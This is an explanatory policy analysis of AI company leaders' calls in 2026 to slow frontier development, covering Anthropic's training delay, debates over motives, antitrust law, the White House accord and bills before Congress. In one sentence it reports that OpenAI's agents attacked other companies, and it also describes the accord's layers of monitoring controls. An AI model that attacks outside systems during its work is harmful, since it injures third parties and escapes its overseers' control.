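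*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause on general release, which protects the public from misuse of new models but does little to slow research. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the 14-day wait, which slows research more directly. This wait is a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require.

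Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use the time and computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a deception would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. That is somewhat plausible, since many Anthropic staff worry about AI, but they would need to know the original schedule to recognize the deception.

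### How much the delays slow progress

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group assumed that Anthropic's other research would continue, and it did not count the effect of the staff transfer.

If research continues during a six-week delay, Anthropic loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it, which can amount to just a few days of research. If the new model would make research 6% faster than existing models do, Anthropic loses about two and a half days by having it 42 days later (42 × 0.06). If the model would make research 50% faster, the loss is 21 days. This calculation is much cruder than the group's model. And if a rival is the first to build a dangerous model, a delay at Anthropic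 may not postpone the danger.

The group expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it while AI increasingly automates its own development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the training delay but applies to each new model, so its effects can accumulate. However, Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment and could drop it just as it starts to matter.

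These delays also come as progress has sped up. At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

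At double its earlier speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks of a 13-week quarter and still make more progress than it used to make in a full quarter. The remaining seven weeks would produce as much as 14 weeks at the old rate.

METR's estimate also allows a rough check on the AI Futures Project's figure of two or three days. If AI assistance accounts for the whole doubling, and the doubling built up over a year in which Anthropic produced four generations of models, then each generation made research about 19% faster. Going without the next one for 42 days would then delay research by about eight days, which is three or four times the AI Futures Project's estimate but still far less than six weeks.

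METR's result covers tasks with clear goals, and models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work. Outsiders can't check all of the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR separately concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. Williams and Freund had warned in March that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" because such reports rely largely on self-reporting.

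On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Under the 2025 policy, an equivalent threshold would have called for safeguards that Anthropic had never fully defined. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's plans for when the threshold is met include ambitious security research, complete records of AI development and systematic alignment tests. They don't include an automatic pause, but Anthropic chose to delay training anyway.

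### The leaked bill

Companies also lobby. Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic could not safely slow down because its rivals would not, then by its own logic it had to push harder for regulation. The public learned in October 2026 what Anthropic had been asking for in private.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators who tested models would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*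 (2026).

The word "imminent" would have greatly limited the government's power to slow development. An untrained model can hardly pose an imminent risk, so officials would have struggled to impose a delay like the one Anthropic chose in November. They could more easily have acted against a finished model, but by then its developer might have been using it internally for weeks.

In his November essay, six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for more on all three points: an administrative process for blocking dangerous models, licences for outside testers, and freedom for states to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or the October draft may have been what it thought Congress would pass. Its later lobbying will be better evidence of its position than the essay, since a company can support a strict law in public while its staff negotiate a weaker one.

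### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic has carried out the part of Amodei's September plan that it promised to do alone. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry. Altman has promised that OpenAI will also work with embedded evaluators, while Musk and Hassabis welcomed the plan only in general terms.

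Evaluators with access to Anthropic's training schedule and computing records could check whether it postponed a run in November or only relabeled a gap it had already planned. They could also check whether researchers observe the 14-day wait. Rivals would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings, and in METR's case Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

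## Safety concern or competitive strategy

Company leaders who ask for slower AI development may fear the technology, expect to gain from a slowdown, or both. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, raised the second possibility the day after Amodei published his September essay. He thought the request suggested "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the firms they govern. He told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

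### How a leading company could gain

A rule that slows every company equally protects whoever is ahead. Suppose the leading company scores 160 on a capability index, its rival scores 150, and both gain 12 points a year. The rival will match the leader's present model in ten months. If the rule halves both companies' rate of progress, that will take 20 months, and the leader will have longer to charge for its advantage.

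Safety rules also tend to cost small companies proportionally more. An audit that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $500 million. The burden is lighter still for a company that already does what the rule requires. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks Anthropic is in this position. He argues that Amodei has only ever asked for regulation that favours Anthropic, such as making rivals adopt the testing and auditing it already does.

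Sacks pointed to two more advantages in posts that Constantin (2026) covered in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He accused the companies of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, "so you can form a cartel". He also accused them of demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes firms pay for harm their products cause. If a victim sued over an attack by an AI model, the developer could then reply that the government had approved the model.

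Sacks would rather rely on product liability. He told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Liability gives a company a selfish reason to slow down, but only if it believes its models could do such damage, so this motive undercuts the theory that the warnings are invented. It also differs from regulatory capture, because a company that slows down to avoid lawsuits doesn't need to hold back its rivals.

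Warnings can also improve a company's image. Saying that a product could threaten humanity suggests that it is capable enough for office work, and a reputation for caution attracts staff and customers. Anthropic had a particular reason to care about its image in 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on November 19 the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record for a company going public.

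Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The share sale is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests, because someone who believed that a careful company must stay at the frontier would also want the $81 billion to pay for computing power. The sale shows that Amodei wants Anthropic to keep competing, and he has always been open about that.

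Karpf's broader argument doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and that the public can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He has similar doubts about the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that evaluators who work beside its staff and have the same skills, but earn a fifth as much, will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's funders instead match the evaluators' pay to that of its staff, he argues, the evaluators aren't independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal.

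This objection is serious when a company invites the evaluators and can send them away, but less so if the government requires them, pays them and punishes companies that obstruct them. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators, which answers part of the objection, but that requirement doesn't determine who pays them.

### The evidence that the concern is genuine

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers all these theories of a corporate plot "clearly false". *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) traces Amodei's concern to October 2013, when he did not work in technology. That month he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others in a debate about how to deal with the danger of superintelligence, which fills a 62-page transcript.

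Amodei also favoured cooperation between companies before he ran one. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body akin to NATO. This is better evidence than early worry alone, because Amodei was already seeking much the same remedy four years before he co-founded Anthropic.

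This evidence applies only to Amodei, though. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the coalition idea by asking how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for capability limits. He may have changed his mind in nine years, but unlike Amodei's, his support for restraint doesn't predate OpenAI's commercial success. Karpf credits Amodei with believing what he says, but explicitly declines to give Altman and Musk the same credit.

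Alexander also argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, as experts without ties to a major AI company. Hinton fits that description slightly less well, since he worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about AI. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so having a company to promote doesn't always lead people to warn about AI.

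More than a thousand employees of rival companies signed the July statement, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators in. Companies have also accepted some setbacks, including training delays. This evidence and Alexander's history make it very unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to sell their products.

Someone who sincerely fears AI can still choose the remedy that suits their company. Alexander's evidence counters the claim that the fear is fake. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fear is real and objects to the remedy, so most of that evidence doesn't affect Karpf's argument.

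A company's conduct shows how much it cares about safety only when safety and profit conflict. A company that would earn $5 billion by slowing down would do so even if it cared nothing for safety. But if a company slows down at a cost of $5 billion, then safety, or something else besides that money, must be worth at least $5 billion to it.

### Four ways to tell the motives apart

| What to check | If advantage is the main motive | If safety is the main motive |
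|---|---|---|
| Limits on themselves | Leaders prefer rules that cost rivals more | Leaders accept rules that cost their own company more |
| Trailing companies | They oppose rules that preserve the leader's advantage | Some support slowing even if it keeps them behind |
| A higher price | Support fades | Support continues |
| People with less at stake | They are less worried than executives | They are at least as worried |

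Leaders have asked for limits on themselves, but whether a limit preserves their lead depends on its kind. A common speed limit preserves the lead, as in the example above, whereas a ceiling on capability eliminates it. If every company had to stop at 166 points, the leader would get there in six months at the original speed, and its rival would catch up ten months later. OpenAI's proposed capability limits are ceilings, so they could greatly harm a leading company, though a distant ceiling would do no harm for now.

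Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is harder to judge because its effect on competition depends on which companies have to wait. The leader keeps its advantage if every company has to wait whenever it beats its own previous model, but trailing companies can catch up if only those that advance the whole frontier have to wait. Anthropic circulated a weaker bill in Congress before the November essay, which is a reason not to judge its motives by the public proposal alone.

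In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read this as an admission of commercial motives, but a leader sincerely concerned about safety would seek the same kind of deal, because companies are unlikely to join an agreement that makes them lose their place in the market.

Meta and xAI were both a few months behind OpenAI, but Zuckerberg and Musk disagreed about a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg rejected it, as a rival would if he thought it protected the leading companies. Musk endorsed it, which seems to favour the safety explanation. But a trailing company may also support a slowdown because it hopes to catch up while the leaders wait, and Musk never said which limits xAI would accept. Neither response is strong evidence of the leading companies' motives.

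Support for slowing down has survived small sacrifices better than large ones. Anthropic's six-week training delay did not seem to worry investors. OpenAI held back models and accepted slower research after its agents attacked other companies, but it might have done the same out of fear of lawsuits. Anthropic had promised to stop even if its competitors did not, but when that promise threatened to become expensive, the company replaced it with a much weaker one and gave competition as its main reason.

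In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders cannot tell how large these sacrifices were without knowing what the company expected to earn from each choice. None of the delays in 2026 has caused a company to lose its place near the frontier, so it is still unknown whether support for slowing would survive such a loss.

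Many ordinary employees have a financial interest because they own shares in their companies. The most useful evidence comes from people who went against their employer or gave up money. The 62 Meta employees who signed the July statement did so without encouragement from Zuckerberg, and Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic stock by resigning. Alexander also cites Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment nonprofit and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after human-level AI.

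These people are at least as worried as the executives, and several want stronger measures. Coxon, for instance, was open to a temporary ban, which Amodei rejects. One would expect this difference if everyone believes the danger is real but money makes executives more cautious about the remedy. But people who leave over safety tend to be the most worried to begin with, so the same difference could appear whatever the executives' motives.

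Much of what AI company leaders say doesn't show whether they are motivated by safety or competitive strategy. A leader who fears AI and one who wants an advantage over competitors would both ask for a law that binds every company, praise cooperation and refuse to stop alone. If both are equally likely to ask for such a law, the request is not evidence for one motive over the other.

### Should a worried company stop alone?

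Sacks objected that if Amodei believes AI could cause a catastrophe, he could stop building it. He said he would support the companies if their unreleased models scared them into slowing down, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

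Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down. But he also advises two rivals to agree to slow down, which would leave Google, xAI and the Chinese developers free to continue. The two companies could gain some time, but only until someone else caught up.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, led the effort. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The center called the signers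 "a rare coalition" in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

The signers did not ask Anthropic to stop, and could hardly have agreed to, since they included both the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon. Verdon, also known as Beff Jezos, is a leading voice of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also highlights the signer Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. A signature is therefore evidence of distrust in Anthropic, not of support for a slowdown. The signatures also don't show what current insiders think. The roughly 90 people named on the site include several former employees of frontier companies, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, but none lists a frontier company as a current employer.

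The factual charges are partly right. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but it did so in a published policy and explained why, so it is unfair to say it did this "quietly". The leaked bill supports the complaint about lobbying. The claim that Anthropic is racing is more disputed. Amodei denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants to lead by example, and asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

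Alexander's October 2026 essay *Against SURA* gives the most developed answer to the demand to stop alone. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition and summarises his argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Supporters of SURA think that companies and countries that take alignment seriously must stop even if others carry on, and that employees who take it seriously should quit.

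Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks it will probably fail, so much of the chance of a good outcome depends on Plan C, in which there is no pause and somebody builds superintelligence. He wants the builder to be a company that takes alignment seriously. If the most careful companies stop and their most worried employees leave, careless companies will determine the outcome. He therefore wants to work for a pause without giving up the careful companies' position in case it never comes.

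Mowshowitz thinks the point about Plan C is Alexander's strongest, but doubts that a little more pressure to stop would do the harm Alexander fears. Mowshowitz thinks that a few resignations won't leave Anthropic without careful people, and that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously help to spread it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to accelerating. In his description, the careful companies race to widen their lead, then agree on a pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerous. They then devote themselves to making one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin objects that every side in a conflict believes it is the good one, so a principle that lets the good side race lets everyone race.

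Alexander answers that he never recommended racing as a first resort. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

His argument supports staying near the frontier, but it justifies full speed only if rivals don't speed up too. Suppose a careful company moving at a moderate pace would reach dangerous AI in 24 months, and a careless rival would reach it in 27. The careful company could pause for three months to study a nearly dangerous model. At full speed, it would get there in 18 months. If the rival still needed 27, the careful company would have nine months for that study, and racing would look attractive.

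But a leader's progress may help or provoke its rivals. If the race brings the rival's date forward to 22 months, the careful company has four months with the nearly dangerous model. It has gained one month of late study and lost six months of earlier work, so racing is worthwhile only if one late month is worth more than six early ones. Amodei might think it is, since he considers more capable models far more useful for alignment research. Yet he also says that being ahead accelerates the field, which makes this version of the example, where the rival speeds up, more realistic than the first.

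The plan also depends on having a lead to use. Alexander's blog had earlier discussed a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and uses its lead to work on safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* says a single leading lab could in theory do this alone, but perhaps nobody would know when AI is about to become dangerous or how big the lead is. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month to use. With a lead that short, the careful company would gain little from Plan C without an agreement, even if it had raced to the front.

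A company can also pause alone without leaving the race for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that one company publicly stop its capability research, define the pause to suit its own organisation, and move staff to alignment work and products. It would resume training if others didn't follow. Irving argues that Alexander attacked only the crudest kind of unilateral pause, one that continues whatever rivals do.

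Irving's plan addresses much of the case against stopping alone, because the company risks only a limited part of its lead. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for one month would still lead by about two months. The pause would also give rivals better evidence of the company's intentions than an essay would. However, a company less than a month ahead would risk falling behind, and the trial might be too short for rivals to respond. Anthropic's November delay was more limited than Irving's proposal, because Anthropic continued its other capability research.

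The case against stopping permanently is reasonable for someone who thinks a careful company can make superintelligence safer. But it doesn't justify refusing to try a short pause, and it gives little support to a company that races as fast as it can.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most careful companies, could get those companies sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits, but judge many others by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

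| Action | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| A company decides by itself to slow down | Lawful |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a law or an exemption | Generally protected |
| Companies share safety research or develop common tests | Often lawful, depending on the effect on competition |
| Companies agree to limit how fast they improve their models | Risky, because they are agreeing to compete less |

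An agreement among competitors to limit competition may be illegal even if there is a good safety reason for it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors could not justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

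On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies made an illegal deal on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

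The plaintiffs' difficulty is proving that a deal exists. Public praise for an essay is not obviously a promise to slow down, and companies may lawfully reach similar decisions independently. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and Zuckerberg's refusal shows that a leader could decline. But a signed agreement with a common limit on the pace of development would remove most of that difficulty.

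Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, asking the government to mediate discussions between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start building confidence in its safety. They can both be right, because a company can invite evaluators, publish its test results and slow itself down without a waiver. Lacking one is therefore no excuse for delaying those steps, though it is a more reasonable excuse for not agreeing with other labs on a common speed.

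*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The danger that Hanley, Rao and Sacks see is real, because companies that may discuss how quickly to improve their models can also agree to release one new model a year instead of two and keep charging for the old one. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the purpose was safety or profit. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the exemption to safety, giving it an expiry date and requiring an official to attend the talks. The companies' response to these conditions would also be evidence of their motives.

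A government promise not to prosecute the companies would not stop subscribers from suing them, and successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Even the plaintiffs in the September case do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The binding law that Amodei proposed in November would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on a speed limit among themselves if Congress set one.

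## How policymakers have read insiders' support

Some lawmakers in Washington and Brussels have treated insiders' warnings as expert testimony. President Donald Trump and his advisers have mostly treated them as self-interested or as a threat to America's lead over China. Chinese state media have described them as an attempt to hold China back. By early December 2026 the warnings had contributed to speeches, meetings and a voluntary accord, but no US law limited how fast companies could improve their models.

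### The first replies, in 2023

On April 17, 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied publicly to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI was advancing fast enough to need political attention. They promised to write rules for powerful general-purpose models into the AI Act, and they asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a world summit, but they did not take up the request for a six-month halt.

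US senators worried more about falling behind. At an Armed Services subcommittee hearing two days later, Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said that pausing while competitors moved ahead was the greater risk. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, wanted safeguards but doubted that the rest of the world would wait.

At the May hearing, Sam Altman, who thought the pause letter had framed the problem wrongly, asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. In July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he recommended a system of testing and auditing. Neither asked for slower development. But an agency that can refuse a licence can also delay a model, so Altman's proposal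 would have given the government a way to slow AI later.

Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, called the May hearing historic because he could not recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them. Eight days later, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. The episode gave sceptics a reason to doubt that the companies would welcome regulation in practice, although a person can want licences for the most capable models and still dislike a particular European law.

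The statement on extinction risk was easier for governments to accept because it did not call for a pause. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted its single sentence in her annual address in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in October, a week before he hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park. He added that Britain would not rush to regulate, and his government set up an institute to test new models. Like the company chiefs who had signed the statement, Sunak accepted the warning without asking for slower AI development.

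### Trump's rejection in September 2026

In July 2026, Altman gave reporters the impression that the White House was open to pacing AI development. Axios reported that he said he had talked with officials there about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". This is only his account, and he did not say the officials agreed. He also described a need that would grow as models became more capable, rather than asking for an immediate slowdown.

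On September 10, Trump dismissed fears of extinction, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three days later, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters asked Trump about the calls for a slowdown. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would never happen. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) notes that he did not say who these forces were.

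Trump was blunter the next day, calling the danger "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia that an audience in Los Angeles could hear. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports his view that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

Trump's remark about winning is a better argument against the United States slowing down alone than against a coordinated slowdown. Suppose the United States leads China by nine months, the middle of Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. If only American companies halved their speed, the lead would shrink by half a month each month, and China would catch up in a year and a half. If both countries halved their speed, China would need a year and a half to reach where American companies are now, and those companies would still be ahead. The remark therefore counts against a coordinated slowdown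 only if China would cheat or if Trump wants the lead to widen.

Trump also questioned the industry's motives. Garekar quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Durbin also found such calls unusual, but he took them as a sign that the matter was serious, whereas Trump thought they showed it was fake.

Trump is probably right that executives don't ask for rules that would ruin them, but they do sometimes ask for rules that restrict a dangerous product for everyone. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. The damage was real, and the limits did not ruin DuPont because it could sell substitutes. Amodei likewise wants a slowdown that leaves each company's commercial position roughly unchanged, so his request would not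 ruin the companies and is not evidence of a hoax.

Trump's argument also conflicts with that of his adviser David Sacks, who suspected the companies of seeking rules to protect themselves from newer rivals. Rules that protect the leading companies can hardly also bankrupt them.

The administration was less hands-off than Trump's remarks suggested. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. Axios wrote that this pushed the administration into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". In June, Trump signed an order that let companies choose whether to submit new models for government review. The same month, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar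 explains that it had to rely on export control law because the United States had no safety law written for AI.

Trump's government was willing to stop a company from offering a particular model that worried it, but Trump rejected a limit on how fast the companies develop new models.

### The White House accord

Trump softened his tone later in September but did not change his mind about the speed of AI development. At the United Nations, he conceded that "we have to be careful" but promised not to stifle AI's growth. He had a private dinner with Amodei on September 27, and Amodei would not discuss it with reporters, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (2026).

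Two days later, more than two dozen technology leaders came to lunch at the White House. Trump sat between Huang and Elon Musk. A chief executive who was there said that Amodei raised safety concerns (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). Altman sent Greg Brockman in his place. That day, Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", while Trump promised at another event that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

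After the lunch, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. He called it "morally binding", and it creates no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer of frontier models should have:

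- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord covers some of what Amodei had asked for in September and leaves out the part about speed.

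| Amodei's September plan | The accord |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator, with no mention of employee-like access |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to agree on standards and best practices |
| Limits on the rate of progress | None |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments, where verifiable | None |

That omission helps explain why Mark Zuckerberg and Huang, who both oppose a coordinated slowdown, could sign alongside Amodei. Each company can still choose its own pace. The auditors also report to a committee of the company's board, so their findings may never reach its rivals. In the version of the two-company game where trust is enough, a company slows down because it has good evidence that the other will. The accord creates some of that evidence but does not require anyone to share it.

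The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text allows both readings because it mentions that the measures might one day become laws or regulations.

The administration has since become stricter about safety checks. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The chairman's role could matter for pacing, because the commission helps enforce the antitrust law that makes companies wary of agreeing on a common speed.

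The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which would fall around mid-February. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December the six companies had agreed under the accord to hire external auditors by December 31, and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

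This is a real change from mid-September, when Trump said the country needed only a smart president. But a company whose controls pass the audit can still train new models as fast as it likes. The deadlines may slow a company that fails its audit and chooses to fix the problem first.

### Congress before the new bills

Congressional leaders initially sided with Trump. On September 13, Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, told CNN there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us". He wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety, and said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China".

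Other members were more eager to act. On September 15, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pressed their leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The two had worked together on AI since the 2023 hearings, after which they proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but as of September 17 none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

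Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has drawn most directly on insiders' warnings. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed halting "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and permanently banning superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that Sanders defended the plan by citing insiders such as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. He wrote that even the people who build AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity".

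Sanders's evidence supports his claim about danger better than it supports his remedy. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low and did not ask for a ban. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose warning Common Dreams also quotes, called the current pace "frankly terrifying" but said no single company or country could solve the problem. A legislator can accept experts' view of a risk and still choose a stronger response than they would. But voters who hear only Sanders's summary may assume most of these insiders want development to stop.

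Public opinion, rather than insiders' support, may explain this political interest. In an October poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans held that view. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar plan. With midterm elections in November, members of Congress had a reason to act regardless of what insiders said, although insiders' warnings may have made voters more anxious.

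### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three more detailed proposals, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the earlier plan from Sanders and Casar.

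| Proposal | Would it slow development? | Releases and tests | Do sponsors invoke insiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Yes, by halting advanced development until a regulator sets rules | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Yes, Sanders quotes their fears |
| FRONTIER Act | Not directly | Independent evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Not in the July statements from Obernolte and Franklin |
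| MONITOR Act | Not directly | Approval needed before release, after independent evaluation | No such appeal in Hashim and colleagues' account |
| SAFE AI Act | It could, through limits on the growth of capabilities | Government tests before internal or public use, with power to block release | No such appeal in Hashim and colleagues' account |

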